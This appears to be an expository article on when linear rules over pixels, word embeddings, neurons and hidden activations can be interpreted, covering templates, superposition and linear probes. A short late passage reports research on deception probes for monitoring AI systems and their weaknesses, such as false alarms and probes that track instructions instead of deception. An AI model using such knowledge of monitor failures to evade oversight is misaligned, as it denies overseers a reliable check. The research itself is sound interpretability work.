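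After a shuffle, the reader still knows that each input is a pixel's brightness and each weight is an amount per unit of ink. They have lost only the position of each pixel. With the original row and column of every input, software can quickly redraw the template. The layout is therefore part of what the inputs stand for. The clinic's rule needs no layout, because "fever" means the same thing anywhere in the list.

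This calls for an amendment to the claim that a rule is only as readable as its inputs. The original argument was about reading a rule weight by weight, and it is right that nobody can do this usefully with pixels. But people read a template as a whole. Its inputs can be uninformative one at a time as long as the reader knows how they fit together and can take in the arrangement at once. Lipton's requirement that every input be individually interpretable is too strict here. (LIME's patches meet it more nearly, by grouping pixels into regions that a person can recognise.)

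Reading a template is less exact than reading a short score. A person can see roughly which images the rule accepts and where more ink would help or hurt, but can't tell whether it will accept a borderline 3.

### Objects that move or vary

A known layout helps only if each position means roughly the same thing in every image. *Principal Sensitivity Analysis* (2014) points out that handwritten digits differ in position and angle, so the meaning of a pixel can vary from one image to the next. Brain researchers deal with the same problem in scans by first aligning each one with a standard brain.

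The rule for the two bars fails when a bar moves. A vertical bar in the left column scores 0 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the rule classifies it as horizontal. No choice of weights works if a vertical bar can be in any column and a horizontal bar in any row. Together, the three vertical bars cover every pixel once, so their totals add up to the sum of all nine weights. The same is true of the three horizontal bars. A correct rule would have to give every vertical bar a higher total than every horizontal bar, which is impossible because the two sets of totals have the same sum.

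The averages fail in the same way. Each pixel has ink in one of the three vertical bars and one of the three horizontal bars, so subtracting one average from the other leaves a blank template.

With real photographs, the template is usually a blend. *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017), a copy of notes from a Stanford course, describes a horse template that seems to have two heads, because some horses in the training images face left and others face right. The car template has to cover every colour and angle but came out red, so a reader could mistake the rule for a detector of red cars only. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech state that a linear classifier has one template per class, and Georgia Tech's *L3 linear classification annotated* lists a class with three separate clusters as a hard case.

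Size causes similar trouble, since a large 0 can put its ink where a small 0 is surrounded by blank paper.

When Borji and Lin used the average image of each class as its template, they classified 63.1% of handwritten digits correctly but only 28.7% of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Even the convolutional network's classification images didn't resemble their classes for these photographs. Borji and Lin suggest this may be because the objects are less well aligned than the digits.

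One remedy is to move the template. When people have to find a target that could be anywhere, *Comparative observer effects in 2D and 3D localization tasks* models them as applying one template at every position and choosing the position with the highest total. Another remedy is to change the inputs. *Evidence for adjustable bandwidth orientation channels* computes classification images from the power spectrum of the noise, which measures the strength of stripes at each width and angle. Moving a whole pattern sideways changes its pixels but leaves its power spectrum the same, apart from edge effects.

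Convolutional networks use the first remedy. Each unit in the first layer is a rule over a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same weights, called a filter, to every patch. A filter for 3-by-3 patches might be:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If 1 is bright and 0 is dark, an evenly lit patch scores 0, and a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right scores 3. With a threshold of 2, the filter detects these vertical edges wherever they occur.

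Researchers display such filters as small pictures, like other templates. Ivan notes that the first few layers of networks trained on natural images learn to detect edges, corners and Gabor-like features, which are short sets of stripes that fade out at the ends. These patterns are simple enough to look much the same in a horse as in a car, so the filters don't have to blend many different appearances.

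Training affects how clear a network's filters are, as it does for the 3s and 7s. Galloway and colleagues found that a strong penalty on large weights produced smooth first-layer filters that carry out basic image-processing operations. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the weights of a digit network became more localised and easier to interpret when they trained it on deliberately altered images too.

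People can read these filters because their inputs are still pixels in a known arrangement. A unit in the next layer receives the outputs of many filters at each position, so its weights no longer form a single picture of light and dark.

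## Rules over token embeddings

A rule about text can take as input either which token occurred, such as the word "excellent", or the list of numbers in that token's embedding. Only the first is readable to an English speaker, because nobody knows what it means for the embedding's 40th coordinate to be 0.31. People often treat the two inputs as the same because software can look up the embedding from the token.

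A list with one coordinate for every token in the vocabulary can record which token occurred, with a 1 for that token and 0 for all the others. *Representational Capacity* (2026) describes a model's table of embeddings as a compressed version of these lists. An embedding has a few hundred or a few thousand coordinates instead of tens of thousands, and its coordinates no longer correspond to individual tokens.

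Adding up the long lists for every word in a text gives the text's word counts. A linear rule over word counts has one weight per word, so a person can read it like the film-review rule. *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (2016) ranked words by their influence on a sentiment classifier with inputs of this kind. Words like "excellent" and "great" ranked at one end, and "worst" and "waste" at the other. The paper also says that embeddings tend to give better predictions, but that word inputs are easier to interpret because each one corresponds to a single word. Ribeiro and colleagues go further and call word embeddings "incomprehensible".

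That is a fair description of the coordinates, but some rules over them turn out to be quite easy to read.

### Why the axes are arbitrary

Word2vec, a widely used method for learning word embeddings, gives every word two lists of numbers, one for the word itself and one for the word as a neighbour of other words. To score a pair of words, it multiplies the first word's own list by the second word's neighbour list, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the products. Training adjusts all the lists until the scores reflect how often words appear near each other.

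Training therefore depends only on the scores, and many sets of coordinates give the same scores. Transforming every word's list with an invertible matrix and making the opposite change to the neighbour lists leaves all the scores the same. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) proves that the transformed embedding fits any dataset exactly as well as the original, so no amount of extra text could show which axes are right. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that tests of word meaning can give different results for embeddings that training can't distinguish, so one method may seem better than another largely by luck.

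Embeddings inside a larger network also have arbitrary axes, because the weights that follow can change to match a change of axes, as they did in the clinic's rule. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) contrasts these embeddings with layers that apply an activation function to each coordinate separately, which encourages meaningful features to line up with the axes.

Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, advises against interpreting specific coordinate values in learned embeddings of categories. A penalty on large values during training can rule out stretching the axes, but not rotating them, because rotation leaves the penalty unchanged.

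A rotation also preserves the distances between tokens, so these can carry information even when the coordinates don't. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) measured the distances between 20,000 tokens in various language models. Models from the same family usually had similar patterns of distances. For Llama 3 models, the patterns before and after they were trained to follow instructions had a correlation close to 1. This second result is less surprising because both versions start from the same embeddings.

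### Word-intrusion tests

Arbitrary axes could still happen to mean something, so researchers have tested whether people can make sense of them. In a word-intrusion test, a person sees the four words with the highest values on one coordinate, mixed with a fifth word with a low value. If the coordinate stands for something recognisable, such as sport, the fifth word should be easy to spot. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

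In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) gave this test to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three people answered each question, and the majority decided the answer. They tested word2vec, GloVe (another popular embedding method), and versions of both rewritten with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder turned each word's 300 numbers into 1,000, most of them close to zero.

| Embedding | Original coordinates | Rewritten coordinates |
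|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 75% |

The original coordinates did barely better than guessing. In GloVe, for example, one of the coordinates that matter most for the word "remote" has "kashmir", "algorithms" and "heat" among its top words.

In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) ran a test that bears more directly on linear rules. They used independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which most words have values near zero and a few words stand out. They produced as many new coordinates as there were old ones, so apart from subtracting the averages, which only moves a rule's threshold, the method just changes the axes. A linear rule can therefore make the same decisions with either set of coordinates.

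Their word2vec embedding had 512 coordinates, and they tested the highest and lowest words on each, making 1,024 questions. On average, three annotators found the intruder in 31% of questions for the original axes and 42% for the new ones. All three chose the correct word in 90 questions for the original axes and 190 for the new ones. They all chose the same wrong word in 120 questions for the original axes and 82 for the new ones.

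A change of axes can make a rule's inputs noticeably easier to recognise without adding any information. The scores are lower than one might expect because most of the new coordinates appear to mean something at only one end. But a recognisable input may still be odd to reason with. For example, one of the new axes picked out the surnames of famous people called David, presumably because the embedding came largely from news articles.

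The original axes score 31%, which is above chance, but other directions might do so too. Similar words have similar embeddings, so the most extreme words in almost any direction may have something in common.

*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) criticises word-intrusion tests for requiring human effort every time and for giving only a yes or no for each coordinate, when interpretability may be a matter of degree. The first problem is smaller now that language models can act as judges. In Musil and Mareček's experiments, GPT-4 found the intruder in 27% of questions for the original axes and 51% for the new ones. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) applies a similar test to the features of sparse autoencoders, using passages of text instead of single words, and compares people's answers with a language model's.

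Any test of this kind is also limited as evidence about a rule, because it uses only the most extreme words on each coordinate, while a linear rule multiplies its weight by the coordinate of every word in the text. A person could recognise the top four words on a coordinate as sports and still not know why "kitchen" has a value of 0.2 there.

### From coordinates back to words

For one common type of rule, a reader doesn't need to know what the coordinates mean. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016) introduced fastText, which looks up an embedding for each word in a text, averages the embeddings, and passes the average to a linear classifier. Suppose that a text has N words with embeddings e₁ to e_N. The rule computes w·(average embedding), and multiplying by w before averaging gives the same total as multiplying afterwards:

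w·(e₁ + … + e_N)/N = (w·e₁ + … + w·e_N)/N

Each term on the right is a single number for one word. The rule is therefore a word-count rule that gives word t the weight w·e_t and divides the total by the length of the text. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (Zolotov and Kung, 2017) uses this step to prove that every classifier of this type has an exact equivalent without the extra layer of weights.

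Take a rule with the weights w = (1, −1) and three words with invented embeddings:

| Word | Embedding | Calculation | Weight of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.6 − 0.2 | 0.4 |
| bad | (−0.4, 0.6) | −0.4 − 0.6 | −1.0 |
| film | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 − 0.1 | 0 |

The text "good film" has an average embedding of (0.35, 0.15), which gives a total of 0.2. The average of the two words' weights, 0.4 and 0, is also 0.2.

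With a threshold of 0, the rule accepts a text made of these words if "good" appears more than two and a half times as often as "bad". A reader can see this from the last column, but not from the weights 1 and −1 alone. The coordinates made the rule hard to read, and here simple arithmetic fully solves that problem.

A word's weight also doesn't depend on the choice of axes. If we apply the rotation from the clinic example, the rule's weights on the coordinates become −0.2 and −1.4, and the embedding of "good" becomes (0.52, −0.36). Their dot product is still 0.4. So a weight on a word passes Karasan's test, which a weight on a coordinate fails.

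Averaging slightly complicates the rule when the threshold isn't 0. If the threshold is 0.15, the rule accepts "good film" but rejects a text with one "good" and two "film"s, because its average is only 0.13. A word with a weight of 0 can therefore change the decision by diluting the others. A reader can see this effect by subtracting the threshold from every word's weight and checking whether the sum is above 0. The weights are then 0.25 for "good", −1.15 for "bad" and −0.15 for "film".

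Zolotov and Kung also show that a rule choosing between two classes needs only one number per word, however many coordinates the embedding has. Every rule over averaged embeddings is therefore a word-count rule, though training on word counts might not have found it. The full embedding still helps during training, because words with similar embeddings get similar weights. If "superb" never appears in the training reviews but has an embedding close to that of "excellent", the rule will treat it as praise. A rule trained directly on word counts would have no basis for giving "superb" any weight.

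Unlike LIME's weights on words, the translated weights are exact for every text. There can still be too many to take in, since a vocabulary may contain tens of thousands of words. But each text uses only a small part of the vocabulary, so a reader who wants to know why the rule rejected a 20-word review has at most 20 weights to look at.

Averaged embeddings are still in use. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes a method that runs each token in the vocabulary through a modern language model once and saves the resulting embedding. To embed a new text, the method averages the saved embeddings of its tokens, with an adjustment for how common each token is. Each token still has a fixed embedding, so the translation works.

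Economists use text embeddings too. In *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, Freyaldenhoven (2026) studies what an embedding preserves if every document is a mixture of a fixed number of topics and word order doesn't matter. Under these assumptions, one could recover a document's mix of topics from the average of suitable word embeddings, using only linear arithmetic. A linear rule over the average would then also be a linear rule over the topic shares. The rule over topics could be much shorter than a list of word weights, but somebody would have to identify the topics first, and real documents only roughly fit the assumptions.

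### Where the translation stops

The translation gives a weight to each token, and tokens aren't always words. A model might split "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able". The weight on "able" is exact, but the reader learns little from it because the same piece occurs in "lovable" and "miserable". *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, shows explanations at the level of whole words by default because pieces can be hard to interpret. For a rule over averaged embeddings, a reader can do this without losing anything by adding up the contributions of a word's pieces. The resulting list has a weight for each word that the pieces can form, instead of one for each token.

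Words with several senses are harder to interpret. "Remote" can describe a village or a device for changing channels, and Subramanian and colleagues found that its rewritten embedding had coordinates for both. An, Kwak and Ahn (2018) mention in *SemAxis* that "soft" is more negative in discussions of sport than in discussions of toy animals, and that "kill" can be fairly positive among people who play video games. With fixed embeddings, a linear rule adds the same weight whenever "soft" appears. The reader still knows exactly what the rule does, but can't treat the weight as a judgement about softness in any one sense, because the rule doesn't distinguish between the senses.

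Word order causes a similar difficulty, because a rule over an average gives the same answer to "good, not bad" and "bad, not good". A rule that receives the embeddings in order, with separate weights for each position, gives each word one weight as the first word, another as the second, and so on. FastText can also give short phrases such as "not good" their own embeddings and therefore their own weights. In both cases the translation is still exact, but the list gets longer.

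A linear rule can't be read as a list of word weights once the numbers for a word depend on the rest of the text. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) notes that a language model's input embeddings don't depend on the surrounding tokens or on a token's position. After the model's first layers, they do, and "good" can have different numbers in "good film" and "not a good film". A linear rule over the average of these numbers still adds up one contribution per position. But "good" might contribute 0.4 in one text and −0.3 in another, so it has no single weight. To find out why its contribution changed, a reader would have to understand the layers that produced the numbers.

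Researchers sometimes average a word's embeddings across sentences to get a single embedding for the word. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, did this with the language models BERT and RoBERTa, also averaging over the top four layers and any pieces into which the model had split the word. The dot product of this average with w gives the word's typical contribution to a rule. But the rule uses the word's embedding from a particular sentence, and its contribution there may have the opposite sign.

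### Directions defined by words

Another approach is to ignore the axes and look for meaningful directions. Elhage and colleagues give the example of subtracting the embedding of "woman" from that of "man" to get a gender direction. The choice of axes doesn't matter here because the words define the direction.

In the earlier example, subtracting "bad" from "good" gives the direction (1.0, −0.4). This is close to the rule's weights of (1, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 would mean they point exactly the same way. So a reader could describe the rule as measuring how much a text's words lean towards "good" and away from "bad". This summary is useful but not exact, because the word "film" has a slightly positive value of 0.06 along the good–bad direction, whereas the rule gives it a weight of 0.

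How well such a direction matches its name depends heavily on the words that define it. An and colleagues paired each of ten positive words with each of ten negative ones and tested how well the resulting 100 directions separated other positive words from negative ones. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive word scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The best pair, "good" and "bad", scored 92.4%, while "happy" and "evil" scored only 67.2%. Adding the ten nearest words to each end raised the average from 78.2% to 80.6% and the worst result to more than 71%.

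This sensitivity can affect conclusions about society, because researchers use such directions to measure bias, for instance by checking how close a set of words for women is to the word "unpleasantness". *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), which repeated an earlier study of this method, found that the measured bias varied greatly between word sets that different papers had used for the same group.

Erk and Apidianaki compared directions with human ratings of things like the size of animals and the cost of clothing. They counted how often a direction put two items in the same order as people did, so guessing would score about 0.5. Some of the results for directions from GloVe were:

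| What the direction should measure | Word pairs only | Word pairs and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of sports | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Intelligence of animals | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Danger of animals | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Gender of first names | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Average over all properties | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The direction for speed therefore gives no information about how fast a sport is, although its name sounds as clear as the others. Ranking words by frequency scored 0.58 on average, not far below the 0.64 for directions from word pairs.

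Human ratings helped only in combination with word pairs, and on their own gave directions that scored 0.54. Erk and Apidianaki suspected that an embedding with hundreds of coordinates left too much freedom, so they shuffled the ratings among the words to make them meaningless. They could still find a direction that fitted the shuffled ratings perfectly every time. Most of their categories had about 50 items and the GloVe embedding had 300 coordinates, so some direction nearly always matches any set of ratings. A direction therefore has to work on new words before it can be named after the property it was fitted to.

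Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, defined 28 directions in the embeddings of large language models, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, by averaging the differences within ten pairs of opposites for each. They had ratings of 360 words from a roughly representative sample of Americans, and compared these with the positions of the 301 words that were single tokens. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found correlations from above 0.3 to above 0.8 when they used numbers from the middle of a model instead of its input embeddings.

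These are good results for a method that doesn't use people's ratings, but a direction with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in those ratings. A reader would need to know which directions are reliable.

Even reliable directions overlap. Kozlowski and colleagues moved the embedding of a word such as "winter" towards "beautiful", then asked the model whether it associated the word more with "kind" or "cruel". Moving a word along one direction changed the model's answers about other directions, and the changes were larger when the two directions were more closely aligned. In the smallest model, the probability of an answer shifted by about 10 percentage points on average for the most closely aligned pairs. This overlap makes it harder to interpret a weight on a direction in the usual way, by imagining that one input rises while the others stay fixed.

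Transforming the embeddings can make the directions overlap less. When Kozlowski and colleagues tried a standard method for this, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. People's own ideas of "kind" and "soft" are related, so directions that a reader could vary one at a time may be further from what people mean by those words.

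## Rules over hidden activations

Linear probes and neurons in a network's later layers are both linear rules that take hidden activations as inputs, and these inputs have no names. How much this matters depends on the layer the inputs come from, because some layers have coordinates worth naming and others have axes as arbitrary as those of token embeddings.

### When a layer's own axes are special

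*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) starts with a two-layer network that has no activation function. Any rotation of its hidden layer can give the same output, because the second layer's weights can change to match, as the clinic's weights did for u and v.

An activation function, such as the commonly used ReLU, changes this. ReLU replaces each negative coordinate with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. It turns the hidden values (1, −1) and (0.5, −1) into (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), which are still different inputs to the next layer. If we first apply the rotation from the clinic example, the values become (−0.2, −1.4) and (−0.5, −1). ReLU then turns both into (0, 0), so no later layer can recover the difference.

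Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a *privileged basis* when something in its design, such as an activation function, makes its axes special. They usually reserve the word "neuron" for the coordinates of such a layer. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain both kinds of coordinates. The residual stream is a running total to which each layer adds its results. No activation function acts on its coordinates one by one, so it has no privileged basis, although Brown and colleagues mention evidence that a few of its coordinates stand out. An MLP block computes weighted sums of the stream, applies an activation function to each, combines the results, and adds the output back to the stream. Because the activation function acts on each sum separately, the numbers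 in the middle of the block have a privileged basis.

An MLP neuron therefore has inputs with arbitrary axes, although its output axis is special. Its individual weights are as hard to interpret as weights on a token embedding, even if the neuron turns out to detect something recognisable.

In many recent models, these neurons aren't quite linear rules either. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) study neurons that compute two weighted sums of the same inputs, pass one through an activation function, and multiply the results. When such a neuron's output is large, the neuron is more like two linear rules than one, because it responds to roughly one direction if the output is positive and another if it is negative.

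Experiments support the idea that activation functions make axes special. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, with the activation function applied along unusual axes. After training, the hidden activations clustered around those axes instead of the standard ones.

Brown and colleagues started with a trained image network that was 92% accurate. They rotated the first layer's values before the activation function, froze that layer, and retrained the rest, then did the same to each later layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the errors were about as bad as if the frozen layers had random weights.

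But training doesn't always produce the same axes. When Brown and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points, the neurons did not match up closely, even in wide networks. Elhage and colleagues do cite cases of similar neurons in different networks, but a person who has worked out what one network's 40th neuron detects can't assume that another network has a neuron like it.

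### Rotating a layer of AlexNet

The best-known test of whether people can interpret individual units better than random mixtures of them is *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). Some earlier researchers had found no difference. *Network Dissection* examined the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, after training the network to recognise types of places. Each of the layer's 256 units produces a map of how strongly it responds at different positions in an image.

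Bau and colleagues compared these maps with images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they marked the areas where its response was in the top 0.5%. They then divided the area shared by the marked regions and a concept's labelled regions by the total area the two covered. If this score was above 0.04, they classified the unit as a detector for that concept, keeping only the best match for each unit. Finally, they counted how many different concepts the layer's units detected.

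Randomly rotating the 256 units reduced the number of these distinct concepts in the layer by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. Rotation removed no information, just as the clinic lost none when u and v replaced fever and cough.

An overlap of 4% is a low threshold, and a unit that detected something missing from the labelled images would not be counted. Bau and colleagues report that using other thresholds changed the counts but not the comparisons between networks. They also asked raters to check the labels for the 194 units in this layer that people could interpret. The raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by other people.

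More recently, Arora, Wu and colleagues studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have" (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). They kept the coordinates that most influenced the verb and replaced the others with their averages. To preserve the model's behaviour, they needed about 100 times fewer coordinates from the middle of the MLP blocks than from the blocks' outputs.

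Arora and colleagues suspect that the privileged basis explains this. Their comparison tests that explanation less cleanly than a rotation would, because a block's output isn't just the same information on different axes. With a better method of ranking neurons, about 200, a tiny part of the model, were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. But Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their fuller circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

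Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 sparse approximations of MLP blocks. The approximations could learn any directions as features, but in late layers, features that closely matched a single neuron typically accounted for about half of all feature activity, and sometimes much more. Such features were much rarer in early layers. The neuron axes evidently matter in large language models too, at least in the later layers.

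### Neurons with several meanings

Even a special axis may not stand for one thing. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers have found neurons in both artificial networks and brains that respond to several kinds of feature. Such neurons are usually called *polysemantic*.

Arora and colleagues describe a neuron in Llama's 30th layer that is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural nouns and verbs in other languages, such as the German "werden". A reader might connect these through plurality. A connection is harder to find for a neuron in the 19th layer whose automatic descriptions mention chemical production processes at one end and French words such as "pourrait" ("could") at the other.

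A neuron can seem easier to interpret than it is if we look only at its strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how easily the texts that activate one neuron can be distinguished from those that activate others. Neurons scored about as well as the learned features when only the strongest activations were used, but noticeably worse when examples came from the whole range. This matters because a linear rule multiplies its weight by every value of the neuron, including the middling ones that are hardest to interpret.

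### Three features in two coordinates

Elhage and colleagues explain polysemantic neurons by *superposition*, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions.

Suppose that a layer has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and stores three features: whether a text mentions sport (f₁), cooking (f₂) or law (f₃). Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Only two directions can be at right angles in two dimensions, so the network places the three features 120 degrees apart:

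sport: (1, 0)

cooking: (−0.5, 0.87)

law: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions for whichever features are present:

h₁ = f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃

h₂ = 0.87f₂ − 0.87f₃

A weight of 1 on h₁ is therefore a weight of 1 on sport and −0.5 on each of cooking and law. Labelling h₁ "sport" would leave out cooking and law.

The label would still work quite well in practice. Here is what the rule h₁ > 0.25 does in all eight cases:

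| Text mentions | h₁ | h₂ | Does the rule fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 0 | 0 | No |
| Sport | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 | No |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 | No |
| Sport and cooking | 0.5 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Sport and law | 0.5 | −0.87 | Yes |
| Cooking and law | −1 | 0 | No |
| All three | 0 | 0 | No |

The rule detects sport correctly except when a text mentions all three subjects. The three directions then cancel out, so the activations are the same as for a text that mentions none of them. If few texts mention all three, the rule will rarely be wrong.

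A rotation can't fix the overlap. In the clinic example, turning the axes back gave each symptom its own coordinate, but two axes can't line up with three directions. The overlap also limits which rules are possible. A rule with weights w₁ and w₂ on the coordinates has these weights on the features:

sport: w₁

cooking: −0.5w₁ + 0.87w₂

law: −0.5w₁ − 0.87w₂

The weights that a linear rule over this layer gives to sport, cooking and law always add up to 0, so a rule that gives weight to sport must also give weight to cooking or law. A negative weight on cooking may therefore be only a side effect of how the network stores its features, rather than a sign that cooking counts against anything.

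A reader who knew the three directions could calculate these weights for any rule, just as a dot product gives the weight of each word in a rule over averaged embeddings. Usually nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers try to find them with sparse autoencoders.

Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in tiny networks that had to store five features in two coordinates. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, each on its own axis, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom interfere with each other, and an activation function can filter out some of the remaining interference.

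Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how far these results apply to real networks. A large network has thousands of coordinates, which allow an enormous number of directions almost at right angles to each other. The overlap between any two features can therefore be much smaller than in the triangle, but a single coordinate may contain traces of far more features.

### Linear probes and control tasks

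A linear probe's weights are on coordinates that nobody can identify, even though its output is named after the property researchers want it to detect. That name can make the probe seem more readable than it is.

Those weights also depend on how researchers calculate them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses two methods. The first takes the average activations of examples with the property and subtracts the average of those without it, like the rule that compared 3s and 7s. The second then adjusts this difference for how the coordinates vary together. For the two brain sensors, the first method would give weights of (1, 0), which Haufe and colleagues call the pattern, and the second would give (1, −1), which they call the filter.

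A high score doesn't show what a probe has found. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on the language model ELMo to label words by part of speech, such as noun or verb. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time. But if the activations reveal which word the model is reading, a probe could memorise that "dog" is a noun.

They therefore trained the same kind of probe on a *control task*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. There is no grammar to find in such labels, so the probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*:

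| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network's score is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labels. The linear probe's score is better evidence, but that probe also memorised a great deal. Considering selectivity can also change a study's conclusion. Probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0).

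*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that a good score on random labels must come entirely from the probe. The paper tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.5% on random labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

Researchers now adapt the controls to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained 50 probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for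 the other.

*Excess Separability* (2026) adds a second control for probes that test whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions. As well as trying random labels, researchers should build the best classifier they can from surface differences between the two sets of questions, and the probe has to beat both. According to the paper, a failed probe shows only that a linear rule couldn't detect the property at that point in the network.

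### Probes that track something else

Several recent studies have found probes that respond to something other than their label. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) found that probes for three types of reasoning were detecting the format of the task. The examples of each type came from a different dataset, so a probe could get the right answer by recognising the dataset. To check for this, the researchers trained probes to predict the dataset itself, compared only tasks with the same number of answer options, and removed information about format from the activations.

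Deception probes have similar problems, which matter more because people hope to use these probes to monitor AI systems. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested published deception probes on honest text that looked deceptive and found that they often raised false alarms, for instance about harmless sarcasm or a model reciting something false. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that some probes detected whether the prompt had told the model to deceive, not whether the model had succeeded. Such a probe could still be useful, but "deception probe" would be the wrong name for it.

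What a linear probe detects depends largely on its training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluated eight published linear probes, which differed mainly in their training data, on models playing characters with false beliefs. Developers had called some of these deception probes, but they had effectively learned from examples of lying, which is narrower than deception because a person can deceive with true statements. More varied examples can help. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, probes trained on just four writing styles also worked on new styles.

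Probes with different names can apply nearly the same rule. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for many kinds of deception. The scores from six of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with each other. A reader who saw these six probes agree might mistake this for six independent pieces of evidence.

### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

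A probe may detect the right property and still reveal nothing about how the network makes its decisions. To test whether the network uses the property, researchers usually remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the network gets worse at its task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits this test to Elazar and colleagues.

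Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied small networks that predict closing brackets. The depth at each point in a string is the number of brackets still open, so in ([{}]) it goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Probes could estimate depth from the activations, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. But removing the depth direction didn't reduce the network's accuracy, while blocking the connection from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy by 97 percentage points.

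Sharma and colleagues found signs that the depth and distance directions help set up the connection between matching brackets, so the network may use this information at one stage even if it is redundant at another.

A feature can also matter to one output and not to another. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied a network that estimates the direction of particles passing through a detector in the Antarctic ice. Its activations included a feature for bright events with little noise. Removing this feature changed the error in direction by 0.034 degrees, about the same as removing an unrelated one. The researchers then trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of that error, and this output did depend on the feature.

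Sometimes a probe's direction does affect how the network behaves. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a direction in the fifth layer of the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B that a probe could read with 100% accuracy. Moving activations along it had a larger effect than the same change in any other layer. But the probe also worked across a wide range of early layers, so its accuracy alone wouldn't have shown which layer mattered most.

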